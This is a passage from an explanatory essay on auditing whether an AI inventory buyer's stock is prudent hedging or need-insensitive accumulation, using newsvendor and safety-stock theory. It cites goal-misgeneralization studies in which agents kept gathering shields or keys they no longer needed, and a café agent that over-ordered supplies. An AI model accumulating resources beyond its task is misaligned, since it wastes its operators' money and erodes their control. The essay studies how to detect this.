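# Testing whether an AI inventory optimiser's stock is precautionary or insensitive to need

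## Why the size of a stock does not reveal its purpose

Inventory management means deciding where to keep stock, when to replenish it and how much to order. Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, describe its aim as having the right quantity to meet demand while keeping holding costs down and avoiding stockouts. Large retailers have begun to give ordering decisions to machine-learning systems. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, list an implementation at JD.com, a similar move at Alibaba and successful experiments at Amazon, where they work.

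When an AI inventory optimiser holds a lot of stock, its owner may want to know why. The stock may protect against uncertain demand and late deliveries, or something in the system's objective or training may make it accumulate stock regardless of need. The reason matters commercially because stock ties up money, and it also matters for safety. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) warns that AI systems which competently pursue a wrong goal may tend to seek power, and an optimiser that orders more than its task requires would be a small, measurable case of an AI system gathering resources.

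Take a warehouse that sells 100 units of one product a day on average, with an AI buyer that places the orders and deliveries that take nine days on average to arrive. If sales came to exactly 100 every day and every delivery took exactly nine days, the shelves could run down to nothing just as the next goods came in. Instead they hold about 365 units on an average day, more than three and a half days' sales. An auditor who sees only those 365 units cannot tell prudence from a mistake, or either of them from indiscriminate piling up. (The warehouse is an invented example. Its figures are worked arithmetic under a normal approximation, which treats demand over a delivery period as following a bell curve.)

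### What a stock consists of

The lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving it, and lead-time demand is the total demand during that time. Here the lead time averages nine days and demand averages 100 units a day, so lead-time demand averages 900 units. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 30 units for daily sales and 2 days for the lead time. Together these give lead-time demand a standard deviation of about 219 units. A buyer that stocked only enough for average lead-time demand would run short in about half of all lead times.

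Keeping more stock raises total holding costs but reduces total shortage costs. The holding cost, h, is the cost of keeping one unit in stock for one day, which covers space, capital and, for perishable goods, spoilage. The shortage cost, p, is the cost of leaving one unit of demand unmet for a day, including lost customer goodwill. In the example, h is 1 and p is 19, and customers who find the shelf empty wait for their goods (backordering).

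The buyer orders up to a stock target of 1,261 units. It adds stock on hand to stock on order, subtracts backorders, and orders enough to bring the total back to the target whenever it falls below. Expected lead-time demand accounts for 900 of the 1,261 units, and the other 361 are safety stock. NC State's teaching page *Safety Stock Analysis* describes safety stock as inventory beyond what average lead-time demand needs, and treats its size as a balance between the cost of stocking out and the cost of holding more.

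On-hand inventory, the units physically on the shelves, depends on luck as well as on the target. The shelves hold about 580 units if lead-time demand comes in one standard deviation low, and about 142 if it comes in one standard deviation high. The buyer's policy is the same in both cases, so the target is a clearer guide to it than on-hand inventory is.

Some stock has nothing to do with risk. When each order carries a fixed charge, such as for a lorry or paperwork, ordering in batches saves money. The extra stock this creates is called cycle stock, and a batch of 600 units adds about 300 units to average stock even when demand is perfectly steady. The oldest formula in the field, the economic order quantity of 1913, sizes batches and assumes that demand never varies. The buyer in the example orders unit by unit and so has no cycle stock, but a real buyer usually does. Petropoulos and colleagues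 mention other legitimate reasons to hold stock, including seasonal peaks, harvests, expected price rises and discounts for large lots.

### How much stock is prudent

The standard answer comes from the newsvendor model, named after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy in the morning before knowing how many customers will come. The model descends from the work of the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1888 worked out how much cash a bank should keep to cover random withdrawals.

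Suppose the target stands at S, and consider one more unit. Let F(S) be the probability that lead-time demand turns out to be S or less. With that probability nobody needs the extra unit, and it costs h. With the remaining probability, 1 − F(S), somebody does need it, and it saves p. The extra unit is worth having as long as

p × (1 − F(S)) > h × F(S).

As S rises, so does F(S). The left side shrinks, the right side grows, and the buyer should stop where the two meet. Rearranging gives the best target S*:

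F(S*) = p / (p + h).

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio, the probability with which an optimal buyer aims to cover demand. In the example it is 19/20, or 0.95. A target that covers demand 90 per cent of the time is too low, because the next unit would save 19 × 0.10 = 1.90 on average and cost only 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. At 97 per cent the next unit would save 0.57 and cost 0.97, so the target is too high. On a bell curve the 95 per cent point lies 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the optimal target is 900 + 1.645 × 219.3, or about 1,261.

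The warehouse's target is therefore what a prudent buyer would choose, even though the last unit of that stock is not needed in nineteen lead times out of twenty. A warehouse with the right amount of protection against shortages has idle goods on most days, so an observer who treats idle goods as a sign of excess will wrongly find excess in every well-run warehouse.

The warehouse keeps its unsold units, unlike the newsvendor, whose papers are worthless the next morning. The same ratio still applies as long as customers wait for out-of-stock items, and a proof that Petropoulos and colleagues trace to 1958 shows that ordering up to a target is optimal in that case. If customers go elsewhere instead, the problem becomes much harder. When there are also lead times, according to Maggiar and colleagues, researchers can derive only some properties of the best policy from theory.

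### Four explanations for one number

The 1,261 units have four possible explanations. They may be prudent cover. The buyer may overestimate risk, hedging correctly against a danger that is smaller than it appears from the buyer's records. The buyer may optimise faithfully for an objective in which someone has set the wrong costs. Or the accumulation may be need-insensitive, meaning that the stock stays high when the risks it could cover shrink or when holding it becomes more expensive. The simplest form of this is a fixed figure. With suitable numbers, all four lead to the same target.

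| Explanation | True conditions | What the buyer acts on | Prudent target | Actual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent cover | Delivery times vary by 2 days; p = 19 | The true conditions | 1,261 | 1,261 |
| Overestimate of risk | Delivery times vary by 1 day; p = 19 | Old records that show 2 days | 1,121 | 1,261 |
| Badly set objective | Delivery times vary by 2 days; p = 4 | An entry of p = 19 | 1,085 | 1,261 |
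| Need-insensitive accumulation | Any | A fixed figure | Depends on conditions | 1,261 |

The fixed figure may even happen to be the right one. Knowing the average demand doesn't help much either, because the safety stock is the product of two unknowns: the number of standard deviations of cover the buyer aims for, and its estimate of the standard deviation. The stock of about 361 units could be 1.645 × 219, but it could also be 2.33 × 155, which a buyer would choose if it aimed to cover demand 99 per cent of the time and expected demand to vary much less.

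A real stock can have causes that nobody listed in advance. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents with real money, put a system built on Google's Gemini language model in charge of a café in Stockholm. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that the system ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café logs fewer than ten purchases on most days. At ten purchases a day and two napkins per purchase, the napkins would last 300 days. However, the purchase count dates from November, and the café may have been busier in spring, when the system placed the orders.

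This looks like hoarding, but it might also be cycle stock, since napkins are cheap, keep for years and come in bulk. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs gave AP a more mundane explanation, which is that old orders drop out of the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, and it then orders again without a record of what it has already bought. That is the developers' likely diagnosis, and no experiment supports it. It also doesn't explain all of the stock. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that the system bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because fresh ones spoiled too fast. That order had a precautionary reason, even if, as AP notes, no dish on the menu used canned tomatoes.

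### Why a change tells more than a level

The explanations can't be told apart unless the conditions that would separate them vary. Comparative statics, a term from economics, is the study of how an optimal choice changes when one parameter changes and the rest stay fixed. If deliveries become more reliable and the buyer has the new figures, a precautionary target in this warehouse should fall, while a fixed one would stay at 1,261.

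*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple game in which a change in conditions revealed more about an agent's behaviour. The agent was trained in a grid world where apples earned a point, collisions with monsters cost a point, and shields earned nothing but gave protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time, so "collect shields when in danger" and "collect shields" both scored well. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on longer episodes, which included periods without monsters, collected shields in those periods at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random. The first agent's test behaviour fell somewhere between the two rules, which is a reason to expect that some inventory buyers will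 respond partially to a change in need, while others will not respond at all.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar pattern in an agent that earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportion, the agent routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys brought it no reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts levels of a similar game by whether an agent's behaviour would reveal which goal it has, collecting keys or opening chests. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests mostly do not reveal this, because an agent that values keys for their own sake still ends up opening chests, but levels with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly do. A warehouse whose suppliers are always erratic resembles the level with 3 keys, because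 a prudent buyer and an indiscriminate one will both fill the shelves. These results come from small game-playing agents, so they show that the pattern can arise in training, not how often it arises in purchasing.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives a more formal argument for intervening, using the example of a doctor treating patients whose diseases an outside observer cannot see. By changing which diseases are present and watching how the doctor's treatment policy adapts, the observer can infer how common the diseases are and how they affect one another. The observer can recover this exactly if the policy is optimal after every change. In simulations with two hidden variables, the method still recovered the causal structure with high accuracy from policies that made sizeable errors. An inventory test can use the same logic but can hardly rely on the guarantee, because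 the question is whether the buyer is anywhere near optimal.

### A definition by behaviour

Need-insensitive accumulation, as defined above, concerns only how the stock responds and assumes no drive or intention. Shah and colleagues similarly define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as carrying out that task well. Their definition requires no internal representation of the goal or "desire" to pursue it, and it allows several goals to fit the same behaviour. By this standard, a minimum stock level that someone set years ago and forgot would count as need-insensitive accumulation.

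The same pattern can also arise in different ways. Shah and colleagues distinguish a flawed specification, where the designers reward the wrong thing, from a misgeneralised goal, where the reward is correct but training still produces a system that pursues something else. A buyer whose reward includes a bonus for full shelves is an example of the first and the shield collector is an example of the second, but their warehouses could look identical.

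*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a further reason for restraint. It roughly defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. By that definition, a buyer whose target never changes is less of an agent, with respect to that target, than a prudent buyer, so it would be odd to treat the fixed target as evidence of a drive to acquire.

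### Three kinds of AI buyer

How a changed parameter reaches the buyer depends on the kind of buyer. A solver receives its parameters explicitly. One program forecasts demand, and another computes the order from the forecast and the costs, which Maggiar and colleagues call "predict, then optimize". If someone changes the holding cost h from 1 to 2 in the input, the solver uses the new value. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is a neural network that goes straight from data to an order, and it has been adjusted over many simulated or replayed histories to earn a high reward. Maggiar and colleagues report that theirs did better than the two-step arrangement on realistic demand data. They give it past sales but no description of how demand varies, so a change in variability can affect its orders only through the sales that follow. A language model that places orders, like the one in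 Stockholm, works from text such as instructions, messages and whatever record of earlier purchases it still has. A higher holding cost reaches it only if someone writes it down or an invoice shows it. With a trained policy or a language model, then, a target may stay flat because the change never reached the buyer.

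## What prudent hedging predicts when risk or cost changes

A prudent buyer that learns of a change in risk or cost should adjust its stock target, and the newsvendor model gives the direction and size of the adjustment. The buyer's costs determine how much of the range of possible demand it should cover, and the variability of demand and deliveries determines how wide that range is.

### The safety-stock formula

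Statisticians call the best target S*, which covers lead-time demand with probability p/(p+h), a quantile of that demand. On a bell curve, each quantile lies a certain number of standard deviations from the average, and that number, z, depends only on the probability. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and 1.645 for 95 per cent. The target is therefore

S* = expected lead-time demand + z × standard deviation of lead-time demand.

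For the warehouse, the first term is 900 units and the second is the safety stock. The standard deviation has to account for variation in both daily demand and delivery times. *Random Variability*, a set of Kellogg teaching notes, calculates the variance (the square of the standard deviation) from each source and then combines them.

Suppose first that every delivery takes exactly nine days. If demand on one day doesn't depend on demand on another, the nine daily variances add up to 9 × 30² = 8,100, so total demand over the nine days has a standard deviation of √8,100 = 90 units. This is much less than 9 × 30 = 270 because busy and quiet days partly cancel out.

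Now suppose demand is exactly 100 units every day but delivery times vary, with a standard deviation of 2 days. Each extra day of waiting adds 100 units of demand, so demand during the wait has a standard deviation of 200 units and a variance of 100² × 2² = 40,000. The variation doesn't cancel out here, because when a delivery comes two days late, the warehouse must cover two full days of extra demand.

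When both vary, and the lead time is independent of daily demand, the total variance V is the sum of the two:

V = L × σ² + μ² × τ².

L is the mean lead time and τ is its standard deviation, while μ is the mean daily demand and σ is its standard deviation. The first term contains L because the buyer faces an average of L days of fluctuating demand. The second contains μ² because μ converts days of delay into units of stock. For the warehouse, V is 48,100 and its square root is about 219. If suppliers tended to run late when demand was high, the true variance and the prudent stock would both be larger.

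### Predictions for the warehouse

Under the normal approximation, the formula gives these safety stocks, in units:

| Conditions | Standard deviation of lead-time demand | Safety stock, h = 1 | Safety stock, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 219 | 361 | 287 |
| Demand standard deviation doubles to 60 | 269 | 443 | 352 |
| Lead-time standard deviation doubles to 4 days | 410 | 674 | 537 |
| Lead times become certain | 90 | 148 | 118 |
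| Demand and lead times both become certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The target is 900 units higher in every cell. Doubling only the holding cost lowers the critical ratio from 0.95 to 19/21, or about 0.905, and lowers z from 1.645 to 1.309, so safety stock falls from 361 to 287.

The two kinds of risk have very different effects. When the demand standard deviation doubles, safety stock rises by 82 units, but when the lead-time standard deviation doubles, it rises by about 313. Lead times account for 40,000 of the 48,100 in the variance, so they dominate the response. The derivatives of safety stock show the same thing for small changes:

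- with respect to σ, the slope is z × L × σ / √V, or about 2 units of stock for each extra unit of demand standard deviation;
- with respect to τ, the slope is z × μ² × τ / √V, or about 150 units of stock for each extra day of lead-time standard deviation;
- with respect to h, the slope is −√V × p / ((p+h)² × φ(z)), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. This comes to about −101 units of stock for each extra unit of holding cost.

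Equal increases in h remove less safety stock as h rises, so doubling h removes only 74 units rather than 101. A 1 per cent rise in the lead-time standard deviation raises safety stock by about 0.83 per cent, while the same rise in the demand standard deviation raises it by about 0.17 per cent.

An auditor should do this arithmetic before deciding which parameter to change. In this warehouse, halving the standard deviation of demand lowers prudent safety stock by only 24 units, less than 2 per cent of the target, so a buyer that hardly changed its stock would be behaving correctly. If lead times were certain, the same change would halve safety stock, from 148 units to 74.

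### How holding cost changes the response to risk

Safety stock is z multiplied by the standard deviation of lead-time demand, so each extra unit of standard deviation raises it by z units. At the original holding cost, z is about 1.64, and after that cost doubles, it is about 1.31. A higher holding cost must therefore weaken the response to risk as well as lower the stock. The buyer now aims to cover a smaller part of the range of possible demand, so it adds less stock when that range widens.

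In the warehouse, doubling the lead-time standard deviation adds about 313 units when the holding cost h is 1 and about 250 when h is 2. The higher holding cost also weakens the response to reductions in risk. Making lead times certain removes 213 units when h is 1 and 169 when h is 2.

This interaction appears in units of stock but not in percentages. Doubling the lead-time standard deviation raises safety stock by 87 per cent at either holding cost, so an auditor who compared only percentages would see no weakening. Percentages do allow a different check, because doubling h should multiply safety stock by about 0.80 at every level of risk. The auditor can check this without knowing how variable the buyer believes demand to be. The 0.80 depends on the shortage cost, p, but even if the auditor has p wrong, the multiplier should be the same in every row of the table with some risk to cover.

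In the last row, the buyer faces no uncertainty and has nothing to hedge, so its target should be 900 units whatever the holding cost.

### Why the joint prediction is hard to satisfy by accident

A correct sign is weak evidence on its own. Meehl (1967) observed in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that as a study in psychology becomes more powerful, the chance of finding a difference in the predicted direction approaches one half, even if the theory has no merit. This is because two groups of people are hardly ever exactly alike, so a sensitive enough study will find some difference between them. Theories in physics usually predict a number, and better measurement makes that prediction harder to get right.

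The same problem arises with an AI buyer. A retrained neural network, or a language model asked the same question twice, will seldom produce exactly the same target. With enough measurements, an auditor will find some movement after almost any intervention, and it will go the "prudent" way about half the time. If a buyer's targets drifted randomly and independently, there would be a one in eight chance that they rose with demand variance, rose with lead-time variance and fell with holding cost. Also requiring a weaker response to risk at the higher holding cost would reduce that chance further.

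Simple rules are a more realistic worry than random drift. Many companies set a fixed service level, such as covering demand in 95 per cent of lead times. A buyer that did this would respond correctly to both kinds of risk, because it would always hold 1.645 standard deviations of safety stock. But it would ignore the holding cost, so its response to doubled lead-time variability would be 313 units whether h was 1 or 2.

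Another buyer might get all three signs right by making separate adjustments. Suppose it had learned to add 313 units when deliveries become erratic and to subtract 74 when storage becomes more expensive. If both happened at once, it would hold about 600 units of safety stock, where a prudent buyer would hold 537. If storage became more expensive and all uncertainty vanished, it would subtract its original 361 units of safety stock and then another 74, leaving a target of 826 units against a certain demand of 900. Tests that change one parameter at a time would not expose this mistake. Changing cost and risk together tests whether the buyer combines them correctly, which is much closer to what "precautionary" means than moving in the right direction three times.

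### Which predictions survive without the bell curve

Real lead-time demand rarely follows a bell curve exactly, and some of the predictions depend on that assumption much more than others. The prediction in the last row of the table depends on it least. If lead-time demand is certain, every quantile equals that demand, so safety stock is zero for any positive p and h.

The prediction that stock falls as holding cost rises is almost as firm. Burnetas, in *Single Period Procurement Under Uncertainty*, derives the critical ratio for a single selling period without assuming a particular demand distribution. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Lead Time and Demand Uncertainties in (r,q) Inventory Systems*, give the same rule for a warehouse with uncertain lead times, where the best target is the lowest one whose probability of covering lead-time demand is at least p/(p+h). Increasing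 the holding cost h lowers that ratio, which cannot raise the best stock level.

The quantile may stay the same, though, even when the critical ratio changes. In one of Burnetas's examples, demand is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, an unsold unit costs 2 and a missing one costs 6. The critical ratio is 0.75 and the best order is 3. If the cost of an unsold unit rises to 3, the ratio falls to 0.67 but the best order is still 3. At a cost of 4, the ratio is 0.6 and the best order drops to 2. For products that sell in small numbers, a test must therefore change the holding cost enough to move the target by at least one unit.

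The result also extends to buyers that order in batches. *Monotonicity Properties of Stochastic Inventory Systems* (Federgruen and Wang, 2011) shows that the stock level that triggers an order and the level to which the order raises the stock both fall as the marginal holding cost rises, and both rise with the cost of backorders. Its standard model allows these costs to grow faster than the stock or the backlog, but still assumes that customers wait when stock runs out, that orders arrive in the sequence the buyer placed them and that lead times don't depend on demand.

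### Longer lead times

A stochastically longer lead time also raises the target or leaves it unchanged, whatever the shape of demand. One lead time is stochastically longer than another if, for any number of days, it is at least as likely to exceed that number. When the lead time lengthens in this way, any given target is no more likely than before to cover lead-time demand, so the buyer may have to raise it to get back to 95 per cent.

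A longer average lead time does not necessarily raise the stock target. If the warehouse switched to a supplier that always took exactly ten days, expected lead-time demand would rise to 1,000 units but safety stock would fall to 156, so the target would fall from 1,261 to 1,156. This is consistent with the rule, because the switch would eliminate the old supplier's occasional lead times of eleven days or more.

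The rule also requires the buyer to minimise its long-run average cost, with a cost next year counting as much as the same cost today. Song (1994), in *Understanding the lead-time effects in stochastic inventory systems with discounted costs*, found that when later costs count for less, a stochastically longer lead time does not always raise the best target. It still does for several families of lead times, including constant, gamma and uniform. This matters for AI buyers because reinforcement learning commonly discounts future rewards.

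Even where the rule holds, it reveals little about hedging. If the warehouse's average lead time grew from nine days to ten and its standard deviation stayed at two days, the target would rise by about 103 units, of which 100 would be expected demand. A buyer that stocked a fixed number of days' sales per day of lead time would also pass this test. Passing can show that a buyer has registered a change in delivery times, but testing for precaution requires examining variability.

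### Changes in variability

The predictions about variance are less reliable. In the normal model, a higher standard deviation raises the target only if z is positive, which requires p to be greater than h. Song and colleagues drop the assumption of normality and show that making the lead time more variable without changing its average (a mean-preserving spread) raises the target if the critical ratio is above a threshold, and may lower it otherwise. The threshold depends on the shapes of the two distributions and can lie above one half.

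Cost doesn't always move in the same direction as the best target. According to *The Effect of Leadtime Uncertainty in a Simple Stochastic Inventory Model*, a more variable lead time always raises the lowest average cost the buyer can achieve, even when it lowers the best target. A stochastically longer lead time always raises the best target but may lower the cost. So an auditor can't use the cost of running the warehouse as a stand-in for the target.

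The warehouse's ratio of 0.95 is probably high enough for the variance predictions to have the right sign. Chopra, Reinhardt and Dada, in *The Effect of Lead Time Uncertainty On Safety Stocks*, compared the normal approximation with exact calculations for lead times that follow a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. In one case, the standard deviation of lead time fell from 5 to 4, with a mean of 10. The safety stock needed for a 95 per cent chance of covering demand fell from 182 to 153 units under the normal approximation and from 218 to 181 under the exact calculation. The approximation got the direction right but underestimated the stock by about a sixth.

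If every possible value of lead-time demand moves further from the average by the same factor, safety stock grows by that factor whatever the distribution, because every quantile moves in the same way. For example, safety stock doubles if demand that was 50 units below average is now 100 below, and demand that was 200 above is now 400 above. *On the Effect of Demand Randomness on Inventories and Costs* uses mean-preserving transformations to study the newsvendor's order and likewise finds a simple relation between the order and the degree of randomness. The interaction with holding cost also holds, because a higher h lowers the quantile and so reduces the distance that the factor multiplies. Changing only the lead-time variability usually alters the shape of lead-time demand as well as its width, and then neither the rise in safety stock nor the interaction is certain.

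The exact sizes are the least robust of these predictions. *Determining Safety Stock in the Presence of Stochastic Lead Time and Demand* gives examples in which the standard procedure, with known parameters, produces results far from those intended. An auditor who knows the real distributions should compute the quantile directly and use figures like 443 and 674 as a rough guide.

### Evidence from real companies

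Company data support most of these predictions. *What can be learned from classical inventory models* (Roumiantsev and Netessine, 2005) analysed quarterly inventories at 722 public US companies from 1992 to 2002. Companies with more uncertain demand, longer lead times and higher gross margins held more stock. The margin result fits the prediction for a higher p, because a missed sale loses more money when the margin is high. The evidence on holding cost was mixed, even though that prediction has the firmest theoretical proof.

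That is weaker evidence against the prediction than it may seem. The study compares inventories on companies' books, not stock targets, and it only observes differences between companies and over time. The volume of business, measured by the cost of goods sold, explained about 70 per cent of the variation in inventories, and demand uncertainty only about 7 per cent. With so many other differences, an effect of holding cost could easily be hard to detect. An auditor who can change h for a single AI buyer while keeping everything else constant has a much better chance of seeing it.

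## When a prudent optimiser's stock stays flat or moves the other way

A buyer that minimises its costs perfectly will sometimes leave its stock target unchanged when risk rises, and sometimes cut it. An auditor who doesn't know when this happens may mistake correct behaviour for an error or for accumulation that is insensitive to need.

### Low critical ratios

The simplest exceptions follow from the normal formula, in which more variability raises the target only if the critical ratio is above one half. At exactly one half, a missing unit costs as much as an idle one, and the prudent target equals expected lead-time demand, no matter how erratic demand and deliveries are.

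When the ratio is below one half, an idle unit costs more than a missing one, so the buyer guards against having too much stock. If the warehouse's holding cost rose from 1 to 38, the ratio would be one third, z would be about −0.43 and the target would be 806 units, or 94 below expected lead-time demand. Doubling the standard deviation of lead time from 2 days to 4 would then lower the target to 723. Ratios this low are unusual for goods that keep, but they can arise with food that spoils within a day or two, or in a test where the tester raises the holding cost steeply to provoke a reaction.

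### Where two distributions cross

The dividing line is one half because the bell curve is symmetric. For other distributions, it is the threshold from *The Effect of Leadtime Uncertainty in a Simple Stochastic Inventory Model*.

Song and colleagues find this threshold by comparing two lead times with the same average, one of which is more variable, with more probability at both extremes and less in the middle. Lead-time demand then differs in the same way. Each case has a curve F(S), the probability that lead-time demand is S or less. The more variable case has the higher curve at low values of S, because very low demand is more likely, and the lower curve at high values, because very high demand is also more likely. The curves cross once, and the threshold is the value of F(S) where they cross. If the critical ratio is above the threshold, more variable lead times raise the best target.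 If the ratio is below it, they lower the target or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a supplier delivers in 8 days with probability 0.8 and in 13 days otherwise. The mean lead time is 9 days and the standard deviation is 2, as in the warehouse. If demand is exactly 100 units a day, lead-time demand is 800 with probability 0.8 and 1,300 with probability 0.2. With a shortage cost of 3 and a holding cost of 1, the critical ratio is 0.75. A target of 800 is best because it covers demand 80 per cent of the time, which is above that ratio. If the supplier always took 9 days, the best target would rise to 900, whereas the normal formula predicts a fall from 1,035 to 900.

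At the warehouse's ratio of 0.95, the best target would be 1,300, so 800 would be too low. Reliable deliveries would lower the best target by 400 units. The threshold for this supplier is 0.8.

The cause is skewness in the lead times. A delivery can come weeks late but only a few days early, so erratic lead times often consist of many slightly early deliveries and a few very late ones. If the late tail grows while the average stays the same, the middle of the distribution has to move down. A buyer with a ratio of 0.6 or 0.7 sets its target near the middle, while one with a ratio of 0.95 sets it in the tail.

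### How large the reversal is

Chopra and colleagues measured the effect for normally distributed daily demand, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 15, and gamma-distributed lead times. They fixed the cycle service level, the share of replenishment cycles without a stockout, and calculated the safety stock needed to reach it. In the basic model, the best cycle service level equals the critical ratio.

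| Cycle service level | Change in lead time | Safety stock, normal formula | Safety stock, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Standard deviation falls from 5 to 4 | 28 → 23 | 20 → 22 |
| 60% | Mean falls from 10 to 8 | 28 → 27 | 20 → 15 |
| 95% | Standard deviation falls from 5 to 4 | 182 → 153 | 218 → 181 |
| 95% | Mean falls from 10 to 8 | 182 → 179 | 218 → 218 |

At 60 per cent, the normal formula gives the wrong direction for the first change. It also ranks the two changes in the wrong order, because shortening the lead time is the change that reduces safety stock. Neither error occurs at 95 per cent.

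The reversal is only 2 units, on a reorder point (the stock level that triggers an order) of about 220. The calculation rounds every lead time up to a whole day, which adds about 10 units to each exact figure at the 60 per cent service level. Without the rounding, safety stock would still rise, from about 10 units to about 12. An auditor who tested a buyer at this service level should expect almost no movement and could easily miss the rise.

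The threshold depends on the distribution of lead times. Chopra and colleagues put it at 0.628 for gamma lead times whose standard deviation falls from 5 to 3. For uniform lead times, it is 0.564 when the range narrows from three days either side of the average to one day either side. For truncated normal lead times, it is between 0.51 and 0.54. The threshold is lower when daily demand varies less.

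The threshold exceeds one half even when lead times are symmetric. Suppose the lead time is 9, 10 or 11 days with equal probability, and the buyer reorders at 200 units, the average demand over ten days. Those units cover demand in 67.2 per cent of nine-day lead times, 50 per cent of ten-day lead times and 34.4 per cent of eleven-day lead times. The average is 50.5 per cent, slightly more than if every delivery took ten days. Demand varies less over a short wait than over a long one, so early deliveries add a little more cover than late ones take away. A buyer aiming to cover demand in exactly 50 per cent of lead times could therefore reduce its stock when lead times became variable.

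### Do companies operate in the range where this happens?

Chopra and colleagues argue that a service level of only 60 per cent is common, because managers usually watch the fill rate, the share of demand met directly from stock. Their example is a product with weekly demand of 2,500 units, a standard deviation of 500, a lead time of two weeks and an order quantity of 10,000.

Lead-time demand then averages 5,000 units, with a standard deviation of about 707. If the buyer reorders at 5,000, with no safety stock, it runs out in half of all cycles. But the average shortage is about 282 units per cycle, out of 10,000 units demanded, so the fill rate is 97.2 per cent. With 400 units of safety stock, the service level is 71 per cent and the fill rate is 98.7 per cent. Chopra and colleagues conclude that companies aiming for fill rates of 97 to 99 per cent are operating at service levels of 50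 to 70 per cent.

This depends heavily on the large order quantity, which covers four weeks of demand. If the same company ordered 2,500 units at a time, a 98 per cent fill rate would require a service level of about 86 per cent, well above the reported thresholds.

A buyer that held its fill rate and order quantity fixed would not show the reversal. The fill rate depends on the average number of units short in each cycle, and making lead-time demand more variable around the same average never reduces that number. In the earlier example, a reorder point of 900 leaves no shortage if deliveries always take nine days. With the supplier that takes 8 or 13 days, the warehouse is 400 units short in one cycle out of five, or 80 units short per cycle on average. The buyer would have to raise its reorder point to restore the fill rate. The reversal applies to buyers that fix a low cycle service level,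 or that minimise costs with a low critical ratio. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the buyer fixes its fill rate, fixes its cycle service level or minimises costs, and a reported fill rate of 98 per cent doesn't show which.

### Choosing the reorder point and the order quantity together

Xin James He (2009), in *The Impact of Stochastic Lead Time*, objects instead that Chopra and colleagues fix the order quantity in advance, although the best reorder point and order quantity depend on each other. In one of his examples, demand is 5,000 units per period, holding a unit costs $1, a backordered unit costs $10 and each order costs $100. Lead times are exponentially distributed with a mean of a fifth of a period. The standard formula, which ignores variable lead times, gives an order quantity of 1,049, while joint optimisation gives 1,850. Using the smaller quantity raises total cost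 by about 6 per cent, from $2,807 to $2,977, even though the reorder points are nearly the same (1,600 and 1,611).

This is a fair criticism of the advice on costs, but it doesn't show that the reversal comes from fixing the order quantity. A second model in the same paper also produces a reversal. It assumes that demand is constant and that each delivery arrives after the shelves have emptied but before the backlog exceeds one order. A higher lead-time variance increases the order quantity and the planned shortage by the same factor, so the reorder point falls. With the costs above, the planned shortage starts at about 95 units. If the variance rose enough to make orders 10 per cent larger, the planned shortage would rise to about 105 units and the reorder point would fall by about 10.

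Song and colleagues provide a better test of the objection because they optimise both quantities. In one example, lead-time demand averages 50 units. It is either certain or Poisson-distributed, as it is when customers arrive independently at a steady average rate. The holding cost is 10 and the shortage cost is 25, so the critical ratio is 0.71. The order-up-to level is the reorder point plus the order quantity.

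| Fixed cost per order | Reorder point, certain → variable | Order-up-to level, certain → variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 → 50 | 52 → 57 |
| 25 | 44 → 44 | 63 → 67 |
| 100 | 39 → 38 | 76 → 78 |
| 1,000 | 16 → 15 | 134 → 135 |

As variability increases, the reorder point rises if orders are cheap to place and falls if they are expensive, while the order-up-to level rises in every row. A larger order keeps stock high for longer after each delivery, which gives some protection and reduces the need for a higher reorder point. An auditor who recorded only the reorder point could therefore see it stay flat or fall even with a perfect optimiser.

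In another example, more variability lowers both the reorder point and the order-up-to level, even when the two are optimised together. The holding cost is 45 and the shortage cost is 55, so the critical ratio is 0.55, and the more variable distribution has a long upper tail. With a fixed cost of 24 per order, moving to that distribution lowers the best reorder point from 84 to 79 and the best order-up-to level from 92 to 86. He is right that the two quantities should be optimised together, but doing so does not restore the normal formula's prediction.

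The order-up-to level is still the better measure for a buyer that orders in batches. Song and colleagues prove that it rises with the standard deviation of lead-time demand whenever that demand is normal and p exceeds h. For other distributions, *Monotonicity Properties* reports that sufficient conditions for the level to move in a predictable direction often depend on properties of the cumulative distribution of lead-time demand, such as log-concavity (its logarithm never curves upwards).

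### Orders that overtake one another

All of these results assume that orders arrive in the sequence the buyer placed them. If later orders can overtake earlier ones, lead-time variance may have no effect on the target. Song and Zipkin (1996), in *The Joint Effect of Leadtime Variance and Lot Size*, describe this as a known result for a buyer that faces Poisson demand and independent lead times and replaces each unit as it sells.

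Such a buyer's stock on hand, minus any backorders, equals its target minus the units on order. Each sale triggers an order for one unit, which remains on order for one lead time. With Poisson demand, the number of units on order follows a Poisson distribution whose average is the demand rate multiplied by the average lead time. The spread of lead times doesn't affect this distribution. If deliveries can overtake one another, a late one leaves the warehouse a single unit short while the others continue to arrive, rather than holding up everything behind it as it would if deliveries had to arrive in sequence.

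Ang, Sigman and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Form Approximations for Optimal (r, q) and (S, T) Policies*, extend the analysis to other patterns of demand and to larger orders. In the notation used for the warehouse, their approximation for high demand is

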